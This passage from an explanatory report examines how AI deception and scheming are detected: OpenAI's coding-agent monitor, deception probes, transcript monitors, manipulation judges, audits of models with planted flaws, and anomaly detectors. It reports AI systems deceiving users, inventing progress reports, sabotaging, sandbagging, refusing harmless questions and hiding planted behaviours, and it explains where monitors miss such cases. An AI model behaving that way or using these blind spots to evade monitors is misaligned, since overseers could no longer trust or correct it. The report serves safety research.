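The fall in the flag rate from 4.8% to 2.1% is more informative than either figure alone. If the monitor makes false alarms at the same rate on both models, the false alarms largely cancel in the subtraction. For example, if they account for one percentage point of each flag rate, flags on real deception fell from 3.8% to 1.1%, a larger proportional drop than in the raw figures. But the false alarm rates could differ, since the two models may reason in different styles.

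The change was much bigger in tests full of opportunities to deceive. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, o3 answered deceptively 87% of the time and the newer model 9% of the time. OpenAI had trained the newer model on similar impossible tasks, including questions about missing images, so some of that improvement may not extend to ordinary conversations.

### No alerts at the highest severity

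OpenAI also monitors the coding agents that its staff use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand's March 2026 coverage of the company's disclosure, the monitor had run for five months and checked tens of millions of trajectories, the records of an agent's work on a task. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. No real conversation triggered the highest-severity alert, which is meant for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

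Many of the moderate alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, so their number doesn't show how often the agents misbehaved unprompted. The absence of top-level alerts is more informative, but how many serious cases it rules out depends on the monitor's recall. If *k* cases warranted a top-level alert and the monitor had an independent chance *r* of flagging each, the chance of no such alerts was (1 − *r*)ᵏ. The table gives the largest *k* for which that chance is at least 5%.

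| Recall on top-severity cases | Most cases compatible with no alerts |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |
| 0% | no limit |

Even 298 cases would be a tiny share of tens of millions, but the number of scheming incidents matters more than their share because a single one could be serious. The independence assumption is also doubtful because the agents are copies of a few models. If one found a way to hide its intentions, other copies would probably do the same, and the monitor might miss every case.

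The lack of top-level alerts is good evidence that false alarms are rare. If the monitor raised none in 20 million benign trajectories, its false-positive rate at that level is at most about 1.5 in ten million. With a recall of 50%, an alert would multiply the odds of a real case by at least 3.3 million. Even if only one trajectory in ten million were a real case, at least a quarter of the alerts would be correct. OpenAI would therefore have good reason to take such an alert seriously, though the absence of alerts is not equally good evidence that there were no real cases.

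Most of the available evidence on recall comes from cases that someone had already noticed. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice. The GPT-5.5 card adds tests of an improved monitor that grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI's staff labelled 21 real internal transcripts as severity 3. The monitor judged each transcript ten times, and about 205 of the 210 ratings (97.6%) were 3 or higher.

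The 210 judgements cover only 21 transcripts, so they aren't independent. Even if the monitor had caught all 21 every time, the usual 95% bound would allow a true recall as low as 87%. The result also applies only to clear cases. On 63 transcripts that staff considered borderline, the monitor reached severity 3 in 69% of attempts and severity 2 in 98.2%. If every borderline case really belonged at severity 3, recall over the clear and borderline cases combined would be about 76%. The difference between severity 2 and 3 matters because human reviewers mainly look at transcripts rated 3 or 4. When OpenAI removed a transcript's category from the monitor's instructions, fewer than half the severity-3 cases still reached that level.

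The monitor's recall at severity 4 on real traffic is unknown because no one has found a real case. The monitor scored 100% and 99.1% on two sabotage benchmarks, but people designed the examples in both.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 on a realistic mix of work before deploying it widely inside the company. The model wrote the next turn in real internal coding sessions that had been cut off early, while a simulator supplied the tools' responses to prevent real damage. A language model asked to pick out the original session chose correctly 52.5% of the time, close to chance. The monitor rated 0.01% of the new turns as severity 3, the same share as for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and none as severity 4. Because this test doesn't ensure that there is much misbehavior to find, its rates are more relevant to deployment, but they still exclude any misbehavior the monitor fails to detect.

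### From one kind of deception to another

A detector can carry over to new kinds of deception only if they share something detectable with the known kinds, and they may not. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may have no component that represents discovered attacks, because each one results from its search for good moves. Deception in a language model could likewise be a pattern in the model's behaviour with no common internal cause.

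Probes have had uneven results. Natarajan and colleagues tested their standard probe on ten datasets of deception by the model Gemma 2 9B. Its AUROC ranged from 0.984, on a set where prompts told the model outright to lie, down to 0.374 on one set from MASK. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson under instructions to protect the company's reputation, gave a truthful answer about the 737 MAX, and received a high deception score. The researchers suspect that the probe reacts when a model departs from what its role demands. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, which would be common in live traffic.

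The researchers then varied the instructions used in training. The standard probe averaged 0.689 over the ten datasets, and the single best replacement averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. That figure is optimistic because they chose each probe after seeing the results. But in a separate test on 16 invented datasets, each with one known type of deception, the probe built for that type beat the standard one in 12 cases.

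So knowing the kind of deception in advance helps, as it did for the judges that Srivastav and colleagues tested on detecting hidden intentions. Probes trained on examples from each dataset scored even higher, reaching at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A developer who ran only this test would expect a nearly perfect detector.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) investigated why probes transfer badly. They trained a probe on role-played deception by Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on two insider-trading datasets and one sandbagging dataset, where it scored 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained on examples from the test datasets scored 0.950, 0.936 and 0.869, so the activations contained the information needed for detection.

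The role-play probe was relying on the wrong parts of the model's activations. Yoo and Skapars broke the activations into 100 principal components, the directions in which they vary most. When they restricted the probe to about 15 of these, its score on the harder insider-trading set rose from 0.706 to 0.929, and a similar restriction raised the sandbagging score to 0.832. But they needed labelled examples from the test sets to choose the components, and researchers lack such examples for scheming. When a language model instead chose components that looked general, without those labels, the two scores were 0.881 and 0.662, still higher than the original probe's. The gain was substantial on insider trading but small on sandbagging, which is closer to what a scheming model might do.

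*Rift* (2026) reports much better transfer. A probe trained only on lies in English had a perfect AUROC in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. It also transferred between model families and between ways of eliciting a lie, although the results across families were mixed once the researchers controlled for answer length. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the poor results elsewhere, because lies about facts may look much the same inside a model in any language but differ from efforts to hide an ability.

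*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), by Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, reports a similar test of monitors that read transcripts. The researchers had language models generate 2,000 transcripts, half of them showing a scheming agent, and used these to choose prompts for the monitors. They then ran the monitors on 7,500 transcripts of agents working in real software environments. The monitors had access to the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

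Prompts that did well on the invented transcripts generally did well on the realistic ones too. The best monitors from a simple comparison of 15 prompts and three models scored 0.853 and 0.866 on a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates up to 20%, where chance would score 0.1. More elaborate tuning mostly didn't help, and sometimes made the monitors worse as they adapted to quirks of the invented data. Storf and colleagues also tuned a monitor on 1,000 transcripts from the realistic environments, but it scored only 0.81, so the difference between invented and realistic data can't fully explain the plateau. Some of the agents that the monitors missed had disclosed a suspicious action but presented it as harmless.

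The realistic transcripts still differ from scheming in ways that affect the scores. The researchers had secretly told the agents to sabotage their tasks, so the agents may have been role-playing. The researchers also excluded the 49% of sabotage attempts that failed, so the results don't show how well the monitors catch failed attempts.

Half the remaining transcripts showed scheming, and the monitor's score of 0.866 is its average recall over a generous range of false-positive rates, from 0 to 20%. Rates up to 0.1% make up only 1/200 of that range, so the monitor could catch no scheming at those rates and still have nearly the same score. If one transcript in 1,000 showed scheming, a monitor with 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 0.4%.

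## Detecting kinds of misbehaviour that nobody listed

Most monitors work from a list of the kinds of misbehaviour they should flag. A prompted language model gets the list in its instructions. A trained classifier gets it from its labelled examples, and nobody may ever have written it down. The test cases usually come from the same list, so a good score shows only that the detector finds kinds its developers had already thought of. Testing it on other kinds is awkward, because anyone who writes a test case for a new kind has thought of it too. Researchers therefore usually take a kind they know and hide it from the detector. (Methods that model only normal behaviour need no list in the first place.)

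A classifier can miss even a listed kind of misbehaviour when the topic changes. In their study of hidden intentions, Srivastav and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise each kind of manipulation from answers on one topic, then tested them on another. One classifier, for example, learned from overcautious refusals to discuss pizza, along with normal answers to other questions, and was tested on overcautious refusals to discuss plants. On tests like this, F1 (the measure that combines precision and recall) fell below 0.15 for several of the ten categories, because the classifiers had mostly learned the topic.

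### Ten hidden intentions

Language models used as judges did better. To test these judges, the researchers set up two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, to manipulate the user whenever a prompt touched on a chosen topic and to answer normally otherwise. They chose two topics per category and wrote about 200 prompts per topic. About half the answers were manipulative.

The table gives the behaviour on each category's first topic. The last three columns give the share of manipulative answers that GPT-4.1 missed when its prompt defined the right category, all ten categories, or none.

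| Category | Behaviour on the first topic | Right one | All ten | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | evasive answers about AI | 23% | 41% | 96% |
| Authority bias | invented credentials on legal questions | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| Safetyism | refusing harmless questions about pizza | 1% | 17% | 32% |
| Simulated consensus | invented agreement about fasting | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Unsafe coding | security holes in Python code | 6% | 1% | 28% |
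| Commercial manipulation | promoting Mercedes cars | 32% | 8% | 4% |
| Political manipulation | extremist views on immigration | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Selective personalisation | echoing the user's views on electric cars | 20% | 9% | 17% |
| Emotional manipulation | making upset users feel guilty about food | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| Disinformation | false claims about China | 12% | 5% | 2% |

On average, GPT-4.1 missed 12% of manipulative answers when it was given the right definition and 20% when it was given none. Missed cases of strategic vagueness account for about 85% of that increase. A hedged answer about AI looks much like an ordinary one, and GPT-4.1 rarely flagged it unless the prompt described hedging as a problem. With no definitions, GPT-5.4 missed over 99% of the vague answers and o3 missed all of them.

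A general instruction to look for manipulation is therefore enough to detect behaviour that most people would call manipulative, such as inventing a law degree, but not behaviour that passes as normal, a difference the averages obscure. Developers are likely to list the obvious kinds first, so the kinds they leave out may be mostly those that a general instruction misses.

Some of these misses may be disagreements about what counts as manipulation. One of the study's examples of strategic vagueness is a public model's answer on capital punishment, which cites studies without taking a side. Many readers would call that answer balanced. The three people who checked a sample of the labels also agreed less often about vagueness than about most other categories, although their majority verdict matched all 40 labels they checked.

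The pattern reversed for commercial manipulation. With the right definition, GPT-4.1 missed 32% of cases and had a false-positive rate of 13%. With no definition, it missed only 4%, but its false-positive rate rose to 32%. The definition seems to have made GPT-4.1 stricter about what it flagged.

### Why a longer list can lower precision

Srivastav and colleagues gave three judges all ten definitions at once. The next table adds the precision each judge would have if 1% of answers were manipulative.

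| Judge | Definitions given | Missed | False-positive rate | F1 | Precision at 1% (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | right one | 12% | 10% | 0.89 | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | all ten | 9% | 29% | 0.83 | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | none | 20% | 19% | 0.77 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | right one | 18% | 11% | 0.84 | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | all ten | 18% | 21% | 0.78 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | none | 27% | 10% | 0.75 | 7% |
| o3 | right one | 22% | 10% | 0.81 | 7% |
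| o3 | all ten | 33% | 13% | 0.71 | 5% |
| o3 | none | 52% | 3.5% | 0.57 | 12% |

On this roughly balanced test, F1 is highest when the judges get only the right definition, lower when they get all ten, and lowest when they get none. If only 1% of answers were manipulative, though, all three judges would have lower precision with ten definitions than with none, because the list gives them more things to flag wrongly in a clean answer. The judge with the worst F1, o3 without definitions, would have the best precision but would miss half the manipulation.

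The same correction applies to the study's finding that more capable models do not detect better. With no definitions, F1 was 0.77 for GPT-4.1 and 0.75 for GPT-5.4, the newest judge tested. GPT-5.4 missed more manipulation but raised about half as many false alarms, so it would be more precise when manipulation is rare.

Some false alarms in the last two settings may correctly flag a second, unlabelled kind of manipulation, but this can't explain all of them. With ten definitions, GPT-4.1 flagged 88% of the clean answers in the political category and GPT-5.4 flagged 6%. It is much more likely that most of GPT-4.1's flags were wrong than that GPT-5.4 missed a great deal of real manipulation.

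### Safetyism at lower prevalences

Even with the right definition, precision falls sharply when the target is rare. Srivastav and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 detected safetyism with a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.99 on a test of 225 overcautious answers and 205 clean ones. The measured false-positive rate was 24.4%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be 17.6% if 5% of answers were overcautious, and 0.4% if 0.1% were.

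Wrong labels may account for part of GPT-4.1's 24.4% false-positive rate. The annotators checked 40 answers in this category, half of them labelled clean, and their majority disagreed with five labels. If all five were labelled clean, a quarter of the "clean" answers were really overcautious, which could explain every false alarm. But GPT-5.4 flagged only 10% of clean answers in this category while missing just 3% of the overcautious ones. It would have flagged most mislabelled answers too, so label errors probably explain less than half of GPT-4.1's false alarms. Even if correcting the labels lowered GPT-4.1's false-positive rate to 10%, its precision at 0.1% prevalence would still be only 1%.

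Nobody knows which prevalence is realistic. The researchers found all ten categories in answers from public models, using five prompts per category that they had written and selected to bring out the behaviour. This shows that the behaviour exists, but not how often it occurs.

The testbed covers single answers with one overt intention each. Srivastav and colleagues argue that detection must be harder in deployment, where manipulation may be subtle or spread over a long conversation. They are probably right if the detector judges one answer at a time. But an auditor can compare thousands of answers from one model, which the test did not cover, and a constant preference for one make of car is easier to see across many answers than in any single one.

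### Removing a category from OpenAI's monitor

OpenAI ran a similar test on its monitor for coding agents. The monitor gives each case a category and a severity from 0 to 4. One of the categories is a catch-all for misbehaviour that fits none of the others. Staff labelled real cases with their correct categories, then deleted the description of each case's category from the monitor's prompt, or cut it to almost nothing, and ran the monitor again.

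Without the description, the monitor still gave 95% of the severity 3 cases a score of at least 2, but fewer than half reached 3, where most human review begins. More than half of the serious cases of a new kind would therefore go mostly unread.

A yes-or-no judge with its threshold at severity 3 would have missed these cases. Because this monitor gives graded scores, OpenAI can still find them by checking lower severities. Reading everything at severity 2 would presumably involve far more transcripts, so the company is developing extra stages that pick out novel or unusual cases from severities 1 and 2.

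The 95% figure is probably too high for misbehaviour that is new to everyone. The other categories stayed in the prompt and may overlap with the deleted one, and the training data for the monitor's language model may have covered the deleted category. Every test case also came from a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI had already noticed, and the kinds it has yet to notice may be harder to spot.

### Starting from users' reactions

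Another way to find unlisted problems is to look for their effects. OpenAI's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used reasoning models to search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. Without a list of faults to look for, the models then assessed whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that might have caused the change.

The search turned up some faults that would be hard to anticipate. One user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted whole rows of data without a backup. In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours.

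Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. This helps in choosing which conversations to read, but a worsening mood is weak evidence that any one conversation contains a violation. If 1% of the other conversations contained one, only about 2% of those with a worsening mood would. Sheahan also tested the judges on labelled conversations, and newer models had higher F1 scores, but that test set contained a larger share of problems than live traffic does.

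The method depends on someone being unhappy. Sheahan reports that it found some faults users seemed not to have noticed, but a user may have no reason to complain if a model successfully deceives them. In one conversation, ChatGPT polished a message asking for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. The search found this conversation only because the person sending the message sounded distressed.

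### Audits of models with a planted flaw

An alignment audit examines a whole model for hidden or unwanted behaviour. To test auditing methods, researchers train a flaw into a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. The investigators have no list of possible kinds of flaw, but every model they examine is guaranteed to have one.

Marks and colleagues ran an early audit of this sort in 2025. They gave a model the hidden objective of reward hacking, or earning high scores in ways its designers did not intend. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Later work replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one such agent found seven of ten planted behaviours.

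AuditBench extends this to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, or giving nothing but praise to people who say they work at Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

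With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

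One tool, which altered a model's internal activations to make its answers more honest, made the audits worse. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads instead of finding the real flaw, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

In an audit of an unknown model, such false leads would become false accusations, but AuditBench doesn't penalise them. If each successful run contained one right guess, only about 6% of even the best tool's guesses would be right. Some of the other guesses may describe real quirks of the underlying model that nobody planted, so the benchmark can't measure precision properly.

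Finding a planted flaw shows that a method can detect that kind of flaw without anyone naming it in advance, but not how often the method would flag a sound model. Estimating that rate requires an audit that includes sound models.

### Models that investigators should clear

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared two models that hid their abilities in tests and three benign models, some with harmless quirks meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had to tell the two kinds apart. It spent 160 person-hours on the first phase and 80 on a second, in which it could also train the models.

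In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic performs before releasing a model. One researcher had two hours to judge three saboteurs and two benign models, using the output of an automated agent.

| Audit | Flawed models | Benign models | Flawed models found | Benign models wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
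| Marks and colleagues | 1 | 0 | by 3 of 4 teams | not tested |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 56 | 0 | in 58% of runs | not tested |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, person with agent | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The last two studies differed in design and tested few benign models, which makes their opposite results less surprising. Anthropic's saboteurs did not try to hide from the audit, while the Institute's first team was trying to fool the second. Suspecting neither of two benign models is compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 78%, and suspecting all three of three is compatible with a rate as low as 37%.

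The automated agent in Anthropic's audit would have done much worse without the researcher. Its overall report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but those notes got lost among thousands of conversations, many with milder faults. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

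None of these audits asked blinded investigators to clear an ordinary production model. Both of Anthropic's benign models had extra training and behaved noticeably worse than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared only in a later comparison of scores. One of the benign models, acting as a monitor, gave a plainly false report. The researcher put the chance of sabotage at under 50% for each, which counted as correct but fell well short of clearing the models.

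The nearest thing to an unaltered model was a benign entry in the Institute's game, Llama 3.1 8B with padding that made it look larger but didn't change its behaviour. The auditors put the chance that it was hiding its abilities at 95% in both phases. They were probably overconfident, and they ran out of time for a test that would likely have lowered their estimate. Even so, the mistake shows that people searching for a flaw can suspect a model that has none.

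Audits of research records face the same difficulty. Human auditors reached an AUROC of only 0.59 on a set of 12 sabotaged projects and 10 honest ones. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of flagged audits would involve sabotage.

A developer can tolerate more false alarms from an audit of models than from a monitor on live traffic, because it has few enough models to investigate each suspicion. If an audit wrongly suspected 20% of benign models, a company with 20 benign models would face about four needless investigations. Missed flaws matter more than false alarms, since audits are usually meant to decide whether a model is safe to release. Suppose that one model in ten has a serious hidden flaw, and that the audit finds 58% of flaws,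 the best rate in AuditBench, while clearing 80% of benign models. Passing the audit would then lower the chance that a model is flawed only from 10% to about 5.5%.

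## Anomaly detection without a list of threats

Anomaly detection uses examples of normal behaviour instead of a list of threats. Developers fit a statistical model to these examples, score each new case by how far it departs from the model, and flag the highest scores. Even the judges that weren't told the category of manipulation had instructions to look for manipulation, whereas an anomaly detector has no description of harm. It might therefore catch a kind of harm nobody has imagined, but its score measures only how unusual a case is.

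### Mahalanobis distance, step by step

One common method uses a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model:

1. Run a large set of normal conversations through the model and record the activations at one layer.
2. Calculate their mean, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
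3. For a new conversation with activations *x*, calculate the Mahalanobis distance *d* from the mean.
4. Flag the conversation if *d* exceeds a threshold, chosen so that only a small share of a second set of normal conversations would exceed it.

$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

Suppose there are only two activations, with means of 10 and 20. Each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. If a case differs from the two means by *u* and *v*, the formula becomes

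$$d^2 = \frac{u^2 + v^2 - 1.6\,uv}{0.36}$$

Case A has activations of 12 and 22, so *u* and *v* are both 2, and *d*² is 1.6/0.36, or 4.4. Case B has activations of 11 and 19, so *u* is 1, *v* is −1, and *d*² is 3.6/0.36, or 10. B is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, and neither of its activations is unusual by itself, but one is above its mean and the other is below, which rarely happens in normal cases. If normal cases follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the fraction of them with a larger *d*² than a given case is e^(−*d*²/2), which is 11% for A and 0.7% for B. A threshold of 9.2 on *d*² would flag 1% of normal cases, and would flag B but not A.

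Real activations have thousands of dimensions and aren't exactly Gaussian, so step 4 uses actual conversations instead of the formula. There must also be more reference conversations than dimensions, or Σ has no inverse.

### Perplexity

A second method scores how surprising the text is to a language model. If the model gives each token *xᵢ* a probability based on the tokens before it, the perplexity of a text of *t* tokens is

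$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If every token has a probability of 0.35, perplexity is 1/0.35, or about 2.9. Because the formula averages over the whole text, a short strange passage can have little effect on the perplexity of a long text. Lowering the probability of 20 tokens in 1,000 to 0.0001 raises the perplexity only to 3.4.

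Perplexity filters work well against jailbreaks that end in machine-generated gibberish. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, measured about 1,400 such prompts with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were mostly short phrases containing code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics could cause many false positives when defending Google's models.

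Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on perplexity and length together because the attacks were long and the unusual harmless prompts were short. It caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people, which read like ordinary prose. Because the classifier learned from labelled attacks, it was not a pure anomaly detector.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) ran a similar filter on ordinary instructions. It flagged 6.3% of them on average when it scored whole prompts and 8.9% when it scored windows of ten tokens. If 0.1% of prompts were attacks and the windowed filter caught all of them, only about 1% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

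### What an anomaly detector still assumes

Anomaly detection does not require knowing the kinds of target in advance, but it depends on three other conditions, none of which is guaranteed in deployment.

The reference data must be clean. If 5% of the reference cases in the two-dimensional example were copies of B, the new mean and covariance would reduce B's squared distance from 10 to 6.3, and the detector would no longer flag B. Contamination on that scale is unlikely where attacks are rare, but a single automated campaign could cause it in logs that an operator assumes are normal.

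The reference data must also cover normal behaviour. It can fail to do so when a user writes in a new language or an agent uses a harmless new tool. A new tool caused this problem for the detectors of hijacked agents that Abbasi and colleagues tested.

Finally, anomaly detection works only if harmful cases are unusual. The plain harmful requests in Jain and colleagues' test collection did not count as unusual, because the researchers had set the threshold high enough to let all of them pass. In robotics, *TMT* (2026) describes how a robot with a planted flaw can pursue the wrong object through a series of plausible movements, while an unfamiliar task can make a robot without such a flaw look abnormal.

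The third condition can be stated mathematically. Let *p*(*x*) be how often benign cases look like *x*, and *q*(*x*) how often harmful ones do. The ideal score is the likelihood ratio *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). An anomaly detector has no estimate of *q*, so it ranks cases by 1/*p*(*x*). This gives the same order if *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) always falls as *p*(*x*) rises, for example when *q*(*x*) is the same for every *x*. It can give the wrong order if harmful cases are concentrated where benign ones are most common. People who want help with a crime mostly write ordinary sentences, and attackers who know about the detector have a reason to make their inputs look ordinary too.

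### Why network security seldom used it

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why years of research on anomaly detection had produced so few systems in everyday use against network intrusions. They argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to what it has seen than things unlike it. A spam filter learns from both spam and legitimate mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic, so it would need an almost perfect model of that traffic. The detector treats everything outside its examples as hostile, which is the closed-world assumption in Witten and Frank's sense.

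They gave several further reasons:

- Errors are expensive. A bad product recommendation costs a shop little, but every false alarm takes an analyst's time, and one missed intrusion can do serious damage.
- There is a "semantic gap" between an unusual event and an attack. An operator needs to know what an alert means and whether the activity breaks the site's own rules.
- Normal traffic varies enormously, even within one network.
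- Researchers lack good public data for testing, partly because real traffic is private.

Most of this carries over to AI systems. The variety of normal use is probably an even bigger problem for a general chatbot, whose users can write about anything in any language. The semantic gap is also wide, because a reviewer can't tell from a Mahalanobis distance of 70 what is wrong with a conversation. But a language model can now read the flagged conversation and suggest an explanation, which analysts' tools couldn't do in 2010. AI companies also have more data than those researchers did, because they hold vast logs of their own traffic, but outsiders still have little access to it.

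Sommer and Paxson still saw a use for anomaly detection, and advised researchers to choose a narrow task and a definite threat. An agent that only processes refunds is a better candidate for anomaly detection than a chatbot because its normal behaviour varies much less.

### Monitors tested on failures left out of training

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether anomaly detection helps a monitor catch failures its developers didn't foresee. Existing monitors may already have trained on any failure a researcher could choose, so the team trained its own. They fine-tuned a guard model, a classifier that scores whole conversations, on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and left seven kinds of failure out of the training data. They then used a language model to check samples of that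 data for the seven kinds. It flagged few matches, and most of those were false positives.

The researchers then fitted a Mahalanobis detector and a perplexity detector to the safe training conversations. They added each anomaly score to the guard's score, giving the anomaly score the largest weight that didn't reduce recall on familiar failures. Every threshold flagged 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations. The table gives recall for monitors based on Google's Gemma 2 9B.

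| Failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
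| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that adding both detectors raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. Those averages include the familiar failures in the first row. On the seven held-out kinds of failure alone, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

The detectors help much more with some kinds of failure than others. With both detectors, recall on insecure code and on lies about tools was below 1%, so flagging 1% of conversations at random would have caught slightly more of these failures. Perplexity failed on the tool conversations because only a few tokens in each were surprising. The Mahalanobis detector used the guard's activations, in which familiar conversations lay roughly along a line from safe to unsafe. It improved most on the guard alone for failures far from that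 line. A model's activations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in training, so a new kind of failure may produce activations similar to those of familiar cases. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue more generally that distance in a model's features is not the same as unfamiliarity, and that larger models and more data don't remove the resulting errors.

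Feng and colleagues had more encouraging results on compute. With both detectors, a monitor based on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model slightly outperformed a 32-billion-parameter guard used alone. But the detectors added only 0.4 percentage points to the largest Gemma guard, perhaps because the researchers hadn't adjusted its training settings. The gain for the 9B model also shrank to about two points when the threshold flagged 0.5% of safe conversations instead of 1%. This matters because monitors need strict thresholds when their targets are rare.

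Training the guard on more kinds of failure was not a reliable substitute. The team trained guards on six of the seven kinds and tested them on the seventh. For comparison, they counted the failures caught by at least one of six guards, each trained on only one extra kind. With the smallest Gemma model, the broader training raised recall on scheming from 36% to 70%, but recall on jailbreaks fell from 46% to 44%.

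The 1% false-positive rate applies only to familiar conversations. To test unfamiliar ones, the researchers translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili. The guard flagged none of them on its own, 10.9% when combined with perplexity, and 98.4% when combined with the Mahalanobis detector.

A small amount of unfamiliar benign traffic would cancel the benefit of adding the Mahalanobis detector. If 0.1% of conversations contained failures of the held-out kinds and 1% of benign conversations were as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones, the guard alone would have a precision of 3.1%, and the guard with the detector 1.9%. The two precisions would be equal if about 0.2% of benign conversations were that unfamiliar.

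Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data cut its false-positive rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6% without lowering average recall. But the benchmark has no harmful Swahili conversations, so nobody knows how many of those the updated detector would miss. The benchmark's only unfamiliar benign material was in Swahili. Some of the improvement on jailbreaks may have come from their strange format, in which case the detector would also flag harmless prompts in that format.

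### Asking whether the reason is normal

A different approach is to look for unusual reasons behind a model's outputs instead of unusual inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, proposed it in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. For example, an AI system might predict what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. On its training data, the system predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief plans to tamper with the cameras, the system may predict the same picture for a different reason. A mechanistic anomaly detector would explain the normal predictions in terms of the model's internal workings, then check whether that explanation also accounts for the new prediction.

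The distinction matters because a model can process an ordinary input in an unusual way, and can also process a strange input normally. ARC hopes the method could detect when a model that has behaved well only for strategic reasons stops doing so. The proposal depends on a precise definition of "explanation", which ARC did not yet have. An unusual reason for a model's behaviour is also not necessarily a bad one. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, lists the link between mechanistic anomalies and bad behaviour among the core problems.

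Experiments so far use simpler statistical substitutes for an explanation. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from a second group. They fitted detectors to easy questions with names from the first group, then tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups.

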